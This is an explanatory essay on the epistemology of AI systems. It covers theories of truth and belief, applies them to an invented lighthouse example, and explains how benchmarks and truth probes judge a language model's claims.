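# What an advanced AI system could know about the world, and how its claims to knowledge are judged

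## The question and the ideas needed to discuss it

Epistemology is the branch of philosophy that studies what knowledge is, where it comes from and how far it extends. Philosophers developed it with human beings in mind, but two of its questions now also arise about artificial intelligence, mostly because of language models. These are programs trained to predict the next piece of text, and usually trained further to answer questions and carry out tasks. The first question is how much a very capable system of this kind could find out about the world. The second is what would make its conclusions true, justified and known, given that any program can print a confident sentence.

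### One claim and four questions

In August 2026 the American company Anthropic published a test in which its language model, Claude, received the raw files from a laboratory instrument and had to work out how pure a sample was. Claude's answer was 96.4%, and the laboratory's own figure was 96.33%, according to Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Claude needed less than 25 minutes, while the laboratory's finished report arrived four days after the first measurement.

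Whether Claude's claim is true depends on the sample, and the laboratory's report is only evidence about the sample. It is good evidence, but if the laboratory took its figure from the same files, a fault in the instrument would have made both figures wrong. The answer also depends on what the claim means. The laboratory's figure of 96.33% rounds to 96.3%, so it contradicts the claim if "96.4%" means "96.4% to the nearest tenth", but agrees with it if "96.4%" means "about 96.4%". Philosophers use the word "proposition" for what a statement says, which can be true or false, and the same words can express more than one proposition.

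Producing a sentence does not show that Claude believes it, since a pocket calculator displays results too. *The Polite Liar* (2025), a paper on how language models make assertions, denies that such models have beliefs, but argues that people can still judge their outputs as claims to knowledge. For example, if a model has no access to a parcel's tracking data, its statement that the parcel will arrive on Tuesday is unjustified, whatever goes on inside the model. Separating the two questions is useful because people can judge whether a claim is justified without first settling whether the model believes it.

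Whether the purity claim is justified depends on how Claude reached it. A proper analysis of the instrument's readings would justify the number, but a guess based on the usual purity of such samples would not, even if it produced the same number. Whether Claude knows the purity is a further question. A claim can be true without being justified, as when a guess happens to be right, or justified but false, as when a careful analysis relies on readings from a faulty instrument.

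### How much a system knows, and how anyone could tell

The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm distinguished the question of how much we know from the question of how to decide whether we know something. *The Problem of the Criterion*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, explains that each question seems to need an answer to the other. We need a test for knowledge to list what we know, but we need some agreed cases of knowledge to check the test. Chisholm saw three ways to respond. A particularist starts from cases and works towards a test, a methodist starts from a test and applies it to cases, and a sceptic says that neither starting point is available. Chisholm preferred particularism, while admitting that it begs the question against its rivals.

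Most testing of AI systems is particularist in this sense. The examiners take some answers as settled and grade the system against them, as Anthropic did with the laboratory's figure. This works only for questions whose answers the examiners already know. For other questions, they must rely on a method they already trust, such as a proof checker or an experiment.

One way to extend the approach is to use an answer that people have found but not released. Biologists asked Co-Scientist, a Google system built from several language models, how certain pieces of DNA that travel between bacteria inside a virus-like shell spread across species. The laboratory had spent years on the problem. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* reports that the system's top-ranked hypothesis, that the DNA takes over the tails of many different bacterial viruses, matched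 the laboratory's confirmed result. According to Horizons' *A new AI can generate correct hypotheses* (2025), the result was still secret because of a pending patent, and the models had received only the research question, an introduction and a list of references.

The test was less clean than it first looks, because the system also had a 2023 paper in which the same team described these pieces of DNA taking virus tails. At the time, the team thought this happened only within a single cell. So the system had most of the parts and put them together. People often learn things by inference from published work, and it would be odd to fault a human scientist for it. But the earlier paper does lower the estimate of how much the system added.

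A dispute from September 2026 raises the same difficulty more sharply. Anthropic announced that 950 Claude agents (copies of the model working on a task with tools) had run for 21 hours and flagged a repeating DNA pattern around a known enzyme. It said that nobody had catalogued the pattern. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, replied that his team had already found it. *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) reports that Mestre regularly used Claude for work and wondered whether Anthropic's team had learned from those conversations, which Anthropic denies. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic's artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) adds that, according to Mestre, his team had been sharing its research with Claude.

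Nobody in this exchange disputes that the pattern exists, but they disagree about where the information came from. If Claude found the pattern in DNA data, it made an inference; if the finding had reached it through Mestre's conversations, it was repeating testimony, meaning something learned by being told. The output would look the same either way. Another biologist objected that spotting an odd cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the discovery lies in working out what the cluster does. This objection is about the extent of a system's knowledge, because a system can know that a pattern exists and know very little else about it.

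### Where a system's information comes from

A language model begins as a very large set of adjustable numbers. During training, it receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each possible next piece. An automatic procedure then shifts the numbers slightly to raise the probability of the piece that actually came next. With enough repetition, the model learns grammar, facts and patterns of argument, because they help with prediction.

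The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes the stages around that step. Developers first collect and clean examples, largely from the internet. In pre-training, they train the model on billions or trillions of these examples, over weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model with narrower sets of examples and with reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs and penalises others. Many recent models also learn to write out intermediate steps, called a "chain of thought", before they answer.

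Pre-training rewards a model for predicting what people wrote, including their mistakes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards answers that people prefer, which may not be correct. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards does reward correct answers, but it needs tasks with checkable answers, and developers use it mainly for mathematics and code.

Text is the largest source of information for models, but they also learn from pictures and audio, and some process sensor data to guide robots. A finished system can also use tools to search the web, look things up in a database, or run a program and read the result. The purity figure came from this kind of fresh input, since Claude worked from files it received for the task.

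Through experiments, an AI system can choose which unrecorded facts to look for, which it can't do by reading. For example, Adaptyv, a company with an automated laboratory, lets human designers and AI agents submit protein sequences online, then tests the proteins and returns the data. Thinking quickly helps less here than in mathematics. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) points out that a candidate solution in mathematics often costs almost nothing to check, while each test in biomedicine is slow, expensive and only partly informative.

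The strongest AI systems of late 2026 solve mathematical problems that had been open for decades and design proteins that work in laboratory tests. They do many tasks as well as human experts or better, and they can work in teams of hundreds for many hours. They still make false statements, often in the same tone as their true ones.

### Knowledge as justified true belief

Knowing that something is the case differs from knowing a person, or knowing how to ride a bicycle. Philosophers call it propositional knowledge, because what one knows is a proposition. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the traditional account of it as three conditions. A subject S knows a proposition P if and only if:

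1. P is true;
2. S believes P;
3. S is justified in believing P.

The phrase "if and only if" means that anyone who meets all three conditions knows P, and that no one knows P without meeting all three.

The truth condition rules out knowing what is false. Nobody can know that 84 is a prime number, however sure they feel. It does not require that anyone be able to check. If someone tosses a coin and never looks at it, it may be true that it landed heads although no one will ever find out. In the same way, an AI system's claim could be true when no person has any means of confirming it. (What it is for a statement to be true is itself a matter of dispute among several theories.)

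The belief condition requires outright belief, something close to having settled the question, and not just thinking P fairly likely. Colin Radford challenged this condition in 1966 with the case of Albert, who takes a quiz on English history and thinks that he is guessing. Albert correctly says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, and he gets most of the other answers right. Radford concluded that Albert knows the date without believing it. Some philosophers reply that Albert has a tacit belief, and others that someone so unsure does not know. A language model that answers correctly and then, when asked, disclaims any knowledge of the subject would raise a similar problem.

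Requiring justification keeps lucky guesses from counting as knowledge. Someone who feels certain, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know it, even if tails comes up. As Rebus Community's *The Analysis of Knowledge* notes, Socrates holds in Plato's *Meno* that knowledge differs from correct opinion because it is tied down by an account of the reason why. A belief can be justified even if the person holding it has never defended it. Most people know that five plus five is ten but would struggle to argue for it. Philosophers disagree about what makes a belief justified. Some say it must fit the evidence, while reliabilists say it must come from a process that mostly produces true beliefs.

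The label "traditional" is a little misleading. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls it a convenient fiction that philosophers ever widely accepted the account, since it was mostly stated by its twentieth-century attackers. Nearly all epistemologists now think the three conditions are insufficient because of Gettier cases, named after Edmund Gettier, in which a justified belief is true only by luck. Most still think each condition is necessary, which is why the account remains the usual starting point. This is also why the dispute about machine belief matters. If *The Polite Liar* is right that language models believe nothing, then on this account they know nothing either, however good their answers.

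### Credence and Bayes' rule

Outright belief is all or nothing, but much reasoning requires finer distinctions. A credence is a degree of belief, expressed as a probability between 0 and 1, so someone who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The 96.4% in Claude's report is part of the proposition, not a credence. Claude's confidence in that proposition, if it has any, would be a separate number.

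Credences should be consistent with one another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates why with a person who has a credence of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its denial. If credences set the prices at which people will bet, this person will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the proposition is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket will pay out, so the person spends $105 to receive $100 whether or not the proposition is true.

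Bayes' rule tells a reasoner how to change a credence when evidence arrives. For a hypothesis H and evidence E:

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) ÷ P(E)

P(H) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before the reasoner sees the evidence. P(E given H) is how likely the evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and P(E) is how likely the evidence is overall.

Suppose that 1% of the batches a factory makes are contaminated. A test flags 80% of contaminated batches and 4% of clean ones, so a positive result is 20 times more likely if the batch is contaminated than if it is clean. Out of 10,000 batches, 100 are contaminated, and the test flags 80 of them along with 396 of the 9,900 clean ones. Of the 476 flagged batches, 80 are contaminated, which is about 17%. Many people expect a much higher figure because they look at the strength of the test and forget how rare contamination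 is.

A second positive result of the same strength would raise the probability from 17% to about 80% if the two tests err independently. The second result adds little if both tests rely on the same faulty instrument or analyze the same data files.

The prior can matter as much as the test. If 30% of batches had been contaminated, a single positive result would have raised the probability of contamination to about 90%. Two reasoners who agree about the evidence can therefore end with very different credences because their priors differ, and Bayesians disagree about which priors are permissible. Subjective Bayesians allow any coherent priors. Objective Bayesians want credence spread evenly over certain possibilities unless there is a reason to favour some of them.

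The rule also explains why surprising predictions are such strong evidence when they come true. Einstein's general theory of relativity implies that the Sun bends passing starlight, and Arthur Eddington's expeditions observed the effect during the eclipse of 1919. When a hypothesis implies the evidence, P(E given H) is 1, so the new credence is the prior divided by P(E). A physicist who had given the theory a 10% chance and the observation a 20% chance should have raised their credence in the theory to 50%. If they had given the observation a 90% chance, their credence should have risen only to about 11%.

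### Superintelligence

Many arguments about what machines could know concern systems far more capable than those of 2026. The mathematician I. J. Good wrote of an "ultraintelligent" machine that would far outdo any human being at every intellectual activity. The usual word is now "superintelligence". In his book of that name, the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines it as an intellect that greatly outperforms people in nearly every field of interest. In these arguments, a superintelligence is still subject to physical law, so it has finite memory, needs time and energy to compute, and must get its information from somewhere.

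A system can be very capable despite such limits. No player can force a win at noughts and crosses against an opponent who makes no mistakes, but a superintelligence would never lose. It might not be able to give the exact number of hydrogen atoms in the Sun. Still, a person would have no good reason to predict that its estimate will be 10% too low because hydrogen atoms are so light, since the system would have already taken that into account.

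## What makes an AI's statement true

Suppose the lighthouse on Sorrel Island, an invented place, opened in 1874. A clerk misread the harbour records, the first guidebook repeated his mistake, and every later writer copied the guidebook. Every text that mentions the date now gives it as 1871, including those used to train a language model, and everyone with an opinion about the date got it from these texts. When a user asks the model what year the lighthouse opened, it answers "1871". The only surviving evidence outside the texts is in the floor beams, which come from oaks that were still growing in 1873, as anyone could discover by sawing through a beam and studying the rings.

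Most people would readily call the model's answer false. Philosophers' theories of truth differ on why it is false, and some imply that it is true.

### Tarski's schema

Almost everyone in this debate accepts a principle that the Polish logician Alfred Tarski made precise. Tarski (1944), in *The Semantic Conception of Truth*, lets the letter p stand for any sentence and X for a name of that sentence. Then:

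X is true if, and only if, p.

The standard example is that "snow is white" is true if and only if snow is white. The left side mentions some English words, and the right side uses them to describe snow. The equivalence looks less trivial with two languages. For example, the German sentence "Schnee ist weiß" is true if and only if snow is white. Tarski used the schema to test definitions of truth, not as a definition itself. He called a definition adequate if all such equivalences follow from it.

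He also showed how to pass the test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Truth* (2006) gives a definition for a tiny language, which runs roughly as follows:

1. "Snow" refers to snow, and "grass" refers to grass.
2. A thing satisfies "is white" if and only if it is white, and satisfies "is green" if and only if it is green.
3. A sentence that joins a name to a predicate is true if and only if the thing the name refers to satisfies the predicate.
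4. "A or B" is true if and only if A is true or B is true.
5. "Not A" is true if and only if A is not true.

These rules cover infinitely many sentences, because speakers can apply "or" and "not" again and again. (Tarski also proved that a rich enough formal language cannot define truth for its own sentences.)

By the schema, "The lighthouse opened in 1871" is true if and only if the lighthouse opened in 1871. It opened in 1874, so the sentence is not true. Philosophers disagree about whether an account of truth needs to add anything to the schema.

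### Correspondence and coherence

According to the correspondence account, a statement is true if it matches how things are. In Bertrand Russell's 1912 version, a belief is true when there is a corresponding fact and false when there is none. The lighthouse did not open in 1871, so no fact corresponds to the model's answer, and the answer is false however many texts agree with it.

The main argument for the correspondence theory is that it seems obvious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Correspondence Theory of Truth* quotes Descartes, who had never had any doubts about truth, and Kant, who took this definition of truth for granted. In a 2009 survey of philosophers at 99 leading departments, 50.8% accepted or leaned towards correspondence, 24.8% deflationary accounts, and 6.9% accounts that tie truth to what people believe or could verify.

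The main objection to the correspondence account is that nobody has explained what correspondence is. The sentence "The cat is on the mat" does not resemble a cat on a mat. Defenders answer that the sentence and the fact match in structure, with parts of the sentence standing for parts of the fact. But then they must explain what makes the words "the cat" stand for that animal. Hartry Field made a similar point in 1972 about Tarski's rules, which specify that "snow" refers to snow but not what makes it so. The correspondence account therefore needs a theory of reference, and it is unclear whether any such theory covers the words of a language model.

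Coherence theorists define a true proposition as one that fits with a certain set of propositions, usually ones that people believe. Fitting has to mean more than consistency. "The first keeper owned a dog" and "The first keeper never owned a dog" might each be consistent with everything people believe about the island, but they can't both be true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Coherence Theory of Truth*, more plausible versions of the theory require that the set entail the proposition, or that the propositions help to explain one another.

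Brand Blanshard argued for the coherence theory of truth in 1939. He started from the premise that we test beliefs by checking how well they fit with our other beliefs. If truth were a match with something outside all beliefs, a perfectly coherent set of beliefs might still fail to match it, and coherence would be no test of truth. Blanshard concluded that, since coherence is the test, truth must consist in coherence. Nicholas Rescher replied that this argument works only if the test is infallible, because a belief can pass a merely good test and still be false.

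Russell objected that too many sets of propositions are coherent. Jane Austen's death in her bed fits one coherent set, and her death on the gallows fits another. In *The Analysis of Mind*, he wrote that a consistent fairy tale is still not the truth. Coherence theorists usually answer that only sets people actually believe count, and nobody believes the one about the gallows. That answer doesn't help with the lighthouse, because people believe the mistaken set. "1871" is true if truth is coherence with what people believe now, but false if truth is coherence with what an omniscient being would believe. Hilary Putnam's 1981 version appeals to what people would believe at the limit of inquiry, so whether "1871" is true depends on whether anyone would eventually saw through a beam.

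The version of the coherence theory that uses present beliefs has the odd consequence that a clerk's slip can move a lighthouse's opening by three years. If the slip makes "The lighthouse opened in 1871" true, then by Tarski's schema the lighthouse opened in 1871. Colin McGinn objects on similar grounds that coherence theorists make the world depend on what people think of it. They can reply that the schema only pairs a sentence's truth with what the sentence says, and does not explain one by the other, but the pairing is enough to produce the wrong year.

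Coherence may still be useful as a method. In *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments* (2025), a language model builds a graph of how propositions fit together, and a more conventional algorithm does the slower reasoning. The user can also "hard-code" the acceptance of firmly established propositions, to tie the result to observed reality. In the lighthouse example, this would expose the mistake if the user fixed the age of the beams, but would preserve it if the user fixed the guidebook date.

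### Pragmatic and deflationary accounts

The American pragmatists asked what practical difference it makes to call a belief true. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019), Charles Sanders Peirce answered that a true belief is one investigators would settle on if they could inquire indefinitely. William James tied truth to usefulness and verification. John Dewey came to prefer the term "warranted assertibility", which a claim earns through properly conducted inquiry. They mainly argued that the correspondence theory, even if correct, has no practical use because it doesn't tell anyone how to find true beliefs or why they are worth having.

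James, Peirce and Dewey would judge the lighthouse's date of "1871" differently. On James's account, it works for tourists and quiz players, but not for a historian who relies on it and looks for the builders' accounts in the wrong year's files. On Peirce's account, it is false as long as the beams survive, because inquiry would eventually correct it from their tree rings. If a fire destroyed the beams, no inquiry could reveal the mistake, and the real date would become what Peirce called a buried secret. Dewey reserved "true" and "false" for the results of controlled inquiry, so he would call "1871" neither, because it was copied.

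Russell objected that "true" cannot mean "useful", since some false beliefs are useful and some true ones are useless. Buried secrets cause similar trouble for Peirce. Many later pragmatists, including Cheryl Misak, reply that they are explaining what people do with the concept of truth, not defining it. This reply avoids the objection but leaves open what makes "1871" false. The pragmatists' remarks about inquiry are still a good guide to how someone would discover that it is false.

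Deflationists think truth has no underlying nature for these theories to find. In their view, there is nothing more to say about truth than what is given by the instances of Tarski's schema, or of one very like it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deflationism About Truth* (1997) compares two truths, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela and that the Earth revolves around the Sun. Political history explains the first and physics explains the second, but there is no common explanation of why both are true. The word "true" is useful because it lets people generalise. Someone who trusts a model completely cannot list and endorse every answer it will ever give, but can say that all its answers are true. The main argument for deflationism is that it accounts for this usefulness without positing a hidden property. On this view, "1871" is false because the lighthouse did not open in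 1871, and no deeper explanation exists.

Critics of deflationism object that truth seems to explain things. Suppose Mary wants to get to a party, believes that it is at 1001 Northside Avenue, and arrives because her belief is true. A deflationist can say instead that Mary arrives because she believes the party is there and it is there. The generalization "People with true beliefs tend to get what they want" then abbreviates an endless list of such cases. Some critics reply that a property that figures in general explanations, as being metal does in explanations of why things conduct electricity, is substantial.

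Accounts of truth differ on whether the whole written record could be wrong, and this difference matters most for how much a machine could find out. Correspondence and deflationism both allow that it could, and they agree about the lighthouse, so the choice between them matters little here. If truth is instead coherence with present beliefs, the whole record could not be wrong, and a system that worked out the right year from the beams would be stating a falsehood until people changed their minds.

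### What training on text rewards

The model's pre-training uses only text, not the lighthouse itself. At each step, the training procedure computes a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the piece of text that came next. If that piece is "1871" and the model gave it a probability of 0.5, the penalty is about 0.69. At 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01. The calculation doesn't use the real date, so if the lighthouse had in fact opened in 1871 and people had written the same texts, training would have produced the same model.

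*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) argues that training optimises for sequences that fit the corpus, and that nothing in this objective "demands or even permits" the tracking of truth. It also argues that rewards added later cannot change this, and that only independent access to constraints from the world could. The paper is right that the objective does not demand tracking truth, but the objective does permit it, because texts are partly effects of the things they describe.

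A model that predicts texts well tends to be right about the world when many of the writers had access to the facts and made their mistakes independently, but not when they copied one another or shared a bias, or when the facts changed after they wrote. If a hundred visitors each read a date stone for themselves, with a one in five chance of misreading it, about 80 will write down the right year and the other 20 will probably scatter over several wrong ones. A model that predicts their texts well will favour the right year. If instead one visitor reads the stone and a hundred guidebook writers copy him, there is a one in five chance that all hundred are wrong, and a model trained in the same way will then favour the wrong year.

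Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025), in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence*, take a view close to that of *Incentives or Ontology?*. They hold that language models track patterns of co-occurrence and not truth conditions, and that making a model larger improves its fluency without changing this. As a description of what pre-training rewards, this is fair. As a description of what finished systems can do, it is hard to square with their solutions to mathematical problems that had been open for decades, since nobody had written down the answers for a model to agree with. With reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, moreover, the training signal no longer depends only on what people wrote. (Whether anything inside a model marks statements as true is a separate question, which researchers test in other ways.)

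### The octopus argument

Some critics would say that the model's answer is neither true nor false. Their best-known argument comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller, who in 2020 imagined two English speakers stranded on separate islands, sending messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it learns which signals tend to follow which. One day it cuts the cable and starts replying in place of one islander. It manages small talk. Then the other islander, with a bear approaching, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks. Bender and Koller think the octopus couldn't give a useful answer, because it has no idea what "bear" or "stick" refers to.

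As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) explains, they use "form" for any observable realisation of language, such as marks, pixels or bytes. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Someone who wants to reach a conclusion about truth can lay out the argument like this:

1. A system trained only on text receives only form.
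2. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
3. Form alone does not settle what that something is.
4. So the system cannot learn from its training what its words refer to.
5. A system's words refer, as its own words, only if it has learned what they refer to.
6. So the system's words do not refer.
7. A claim is true or false only if its words refer.
8. So the system's sentences are not true or false as its own claims.

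The phrase "as its own claims" matters because a reader can still take "The lighthouse opened in 1871" as an English sentence and find it false, just as she could if waves happened to wash those letters into the sand. If the argument is right, though, the model has not made a mistake.

The story of the bear is partly a prediction about what such systems will be unable to do, and that prediction has held up poorly. Systems that learned mostly from text now design proteins that work in laboratory tests. But the numbered argument doesn't depend on the octopus giving bad advice. A defender could grant that the advice is excellent and still say that only the islander connects it to actual sticks.

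### The reply from semantic externalism

Semantic externalists hold that what a word refers to depends on facts outside the speaker's mind, so they reject step 5. Putnam admitted that he could not tell an elm from a beech, but his word "elm" still referred to elms because other people in his community could tell the difference. Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. Many people have heard only one thing about Giuseppe Peano, that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, but Richard Dedekind found them first. When these people repeat the claim, they are saying something false about Peano rather than something true about Dedekind, because a chain of speakers connects their use of the name to Peano.

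Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen apply this to AI in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (2023). On their view, words need the right kind of natural history to refer, but their user doesn't need any particular beliefs, experiences or abilities. A model's training text has such a history, even if the model cannot examine it. People who had been to Sorrel Island passed on words about it to people who wrote books, and those books became part of the training data. If that history is enough for reference, the model's answer is about the real lighthouse, and it is false in the same way as the common belief about Peano.

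*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) answers that Kripke required more than a chain of speakers. A speaker who borrows a name must also intend to use it as the people she got it from did. Kripke's example was someone who hears the emperor Napoleon's name and gives it to a pet aardvark. If language models have no intentions, they cannot borrow names in Kripke's way. An externalist might reply that the aardvark's owner breaks the chain by intending something new, while a model that carries on the community's usage does not. It isn't clear that carrying on the usage satisfies Kripke's condition, and much depends on whether a model can intend anything.

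*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises a different worry, that externalism makes reference look too simple, as if it took only a chain from the output back through the training data to an object. It describes a more demanding proposal from Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2026), which sets two conditions but does not require direct contact with the world. A system's internal states must carry information about the world through suitable causal relations. They must also have a selection history that gives them the function of carrying that information, much as hearts have the function of pumping because evolution selected them for it. Pre-training seems a doubtful source of that function, since it keeps whatever helps to predict text. Training that rewards correct answers seems a better one. On this proposal, the words of a model that has received only text might still refer, depending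 on how its developers trained it.

*On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) points out, following Gottlob Frege, that truth belongs to whole sentences, and recommends asking about the truth of a model's sentences as well as the reference of its words. Even a complete theory of how names refer would not explain what makes a sentence true, because a list of names is neither true nor false, even if they all refer. Someone planning a visit to the island, though, only needs the answer to be an English sentence with a settled meaning. She can find it false without deciding whether the model asserted it.

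### Images and action

Step 1 of the octopus argument no longer fits most leading systems, which also learn from pictures and sound. Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this kind of access "fundamentally derivative", because the model receives encodings from a pretrained component and does not explore the world with a body. The point about encodings seems weak, since the human brain also works from processed signals. The lighthouse case depends on where the signal comes from. A photograph of a sawn beam shows the rings whatever the guidebook writers believed, so it gives the system a source of information independent of the clerk's mistake. A photograph of the tower captioned "opened in 1871" does not help in this way, because the caption only repeats the mistake.

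The point about exploration is stronger, but it applies less and less. A system that can run experiments may get a result that contradicts its training data. An octopus that could climb ashore and handle the sticks would be much better placed to learn what "stick" refers to. For someone who thinks reference requires an intention, images and action would be enough only if they also gave the system intentions.

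### How examiners score truth

An examiner usually grades answers against a key, which is only a list of statements that someone believed. If she took her question about the lighthouse from a guidebook that gives the year as 1871, she will mark "1871" right and "1874" wrong, whichever is true.

A few mistakes in an answer key can reverse a ranking. If the key to a 100-question test is wrong on five questions, System A, which answers every question correctly, scores 95. System B learned from the same sources as the person who wrote the key. It repeats all five of the key's mistakes, gets two other questions wrong and answers the remaining 93 correctly, so it scores 98 and ranks above System A despite being less accurate. If developers then use the key to reward a model during training, they will teach it the five mistakes.

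The problem grows as systems improve. A weak system that is right on the five questions where the key is wrong, but wrong on 20 others, disagrees with the key 25 times, and the key is wrong in a fifth of those cases. A strong system that is also right on those five and makes only one mistake elsewhere disagrees six times, and the key is wrong in five of those cases. It therefore makes sense to re-examine the questions on which strong systems disagree with the key. This won't find every error, because System B agrees with the key on all five of the key's mistakes.

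For questions with no settled record, examiners often ask several experts and accept the majority view. This catches individual mistakes, but it can miss errors that the experts all took from the same source. Ten historians who all learned a date from one book provide little more evidence than one of them would.

Tests that use future events are harder to contaminate, because neither the system nor the examiner can have copied an outcome that hasn't happened yet. Someone still has to report what happened, and the question has to be worded so that people agree on what would count as a yes. The method is slow, but it can also work for questions about the past, because a claim about the past can often yield a prediction about evidence that nobody has looked at yet. If the lighthouse opened in 1871, its original floor beams cannot have rings from 1872 or 1873. An examiner who doubts her answer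 key can write that prediction down and then have someone saw through a beam to check.

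## Whether an AI system believes what it says

Suppose an AI model tells a visitor to Sorrel Island that the lighthouse there opened in 1871, and the date is wrong. She can discover the error without asking whether the model believes the date, but that question matters if she wants to predict what the model will do next. If the model believes the date, it will probably use it in other tasks, such as working out how old the tower was when a storm damaged it. If it answered "1871" only because her question mentioned that year, it may give the next visitor a different year.

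### Three accounts of belief

On the representational account, believing something means having a stored representation of it that guides reasoning and behaviour. A woman who believes there is milk in the fridge has something in her head that stands for this fact, and it leads her to the fridge when she wants milk. On the dispositional account, she believes it because she tends to act and react in certain ways, such as saying yes if someone asks or walking past the milk at the shop, regardless of what is in her head. On the interpretationist account, which Donald Davidson and Daniel Dennett defended in different versions, she believes it if that belief is part of the best overall explanation of her conduct. Dennett included machines. People predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and has registered where the pieces are, and in his view a system they can reliably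 predict this way has beliefs.

Suppose a model answers yes to "Did the lighthouse open in 1871?" and also to "The lighthouse opened in 1874, didn't it?" On the representational account, these answers don't settle whether the model has a belief about the date. It may have stored one date and failed to retrieve it for one of the wordings, or it may have stored no date at all, and finding out would require examining the model's internals. A dispositionalist thinks there is nothing further to find. The model has some of the dispositions of someone who believes the lighthouse opened in 1871 and lacks others, so it is only partly right to say that the model believes this. An interpretationist would try more wordings. If the model agrees with whatever year the question suggests, its tendency to agree, rather than any belief about the lighthouse, explains all its answers. If it gives 1871 for 99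 wordings out of 100, a belief in that date is a good explanation and the other answer is a slip.

Economists often measure people's beliefs by offering them a choice of bets. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this doesn't work with large language models (LLMs), which can't receive the money and might not care about it. But researchers can read and change every number inside a model, which nobody can do with a person, so Herrmann and Levinstein recommend looking for beliefs there. Part of their argument, that models do no long-term planning, is now out of date. The agents of late 2026 work on a task for many hours, and their actions provide much more evidence about what they take to be true.

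### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling an internal state belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. A state can meet each to a greater or lesser degree.

Accuracy requires the state to match the truth on questions whose answers the model should have learned. If researchers think they have found the state that marks a sentence as true, it should appear for "Paris is in France" and not for "Paris is in Japan". Accuracy matters because true beliefs should help to explain why the model performs so well. An interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language similarly starts with sentences about whether it is raining rather than about monetary policy.

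Accuracy at telling true sentences from false ones is only a starting point for judging a belief detector, because a model can have false beliefs. If a model wrongly believes that a lighthouse opened in 1871, a good detector should register "The lighthouse opened in 1871" as something the model believes. Researchers also have to test detectors on settled facts, which have other things in common, such as being easy to verify online. A detector could pass the test by picking up one of those properties instead of belief.

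Coherence requires the state to respect logic and meaning. If the model believes that the cup is to the right of the dog, it should also believe that the dog is to the left of the cup. Researchers who can read the model's view of "Paris is in France" and of "Proust was a French author" should also be able to read its view of the two joined by "and". Researchers can test for coherence without knowing the answers. No one knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but a coherent model will not be confident both that it is even and that it is odd. However, a state can easily meet this criterion by accident. A state that tracked whether most people in the West believe a sentence would also be fairly coherent.

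Uniformity means that the same state marks truth in different subjects. If a pattern separated true from false sentences about cities but failed for sentences about numbers, researchers could not use it to read what a model believes about a job applicant. Herrmann and Levinstein describe uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that tracked the truth differently for every subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but people would have no general method of reading them.

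The last criterion, use, requires that the state help determine what the model does. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that is asked whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple into the rain and recommends the umbrella. Researchers then alter its internal state so that "umbrellas help keep people dry" registers as false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state as a belief. If it still recommends the umbrella, the state may be a by-product that doesn't affect the rest of the model.

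### How a truth probe works

The usual tool for finding such a state is a probe, a small program that receives numbers from inside a model and tries to work out something about the text that the model is processing. Researchers build a truth probe roughly as follows:

1. They write several hundred simple sentences, half of them true and half false, such as "The city of Paris is in France."
2. They feed each sentence to the model, which processes it in a series of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for each piece of text. The researchers record the list from one layer at the end of the sentence, where it can reflect everything that came before.
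3. They average the lists for the true sentences, average the lists for the false ones, and subtract the second average from the first. The result is a direction that points from "false" to "true".
4. They score a new sentence by how far its activations lie along that direction.
5. They test the probe on sentences about other subjects.

Suppose each list had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for true sentences and (1, 2) for false ones. The direction is (2, −1), and the point halfway between the averages is (2, 1.5). A new sentence with activations (2.5, 1.2) differs from the halfway point by (0.5, −0.3). Its score is 2 × 0.5 + (−1) × (−0.3) = 1.3, which is positive, so the probe classifies the sentence as true. Real lists have thousands of numbers, and many researchers fit the direction by logistic regression instead of subtracting averages, but the principle is the same.

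Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, found a way to do without the labels "true" and "false". They turned each question into two statements, one answering yes and one answering no, and looked for a direction that gave the pair consistent probabilities. Their method penalises a direction by

(p(yes) + p(no) − 1)² + (the smaller of the two)²

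The first term is large if the probabilities don't add up to 1, and the second stops the method from settling on 0.5 for everything. Probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a penalty of 0.01, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. The method searches for belief by coherence alone, so it has the weakness that Herrmann and Levinstein describe, because many properties other than truth are coherent.

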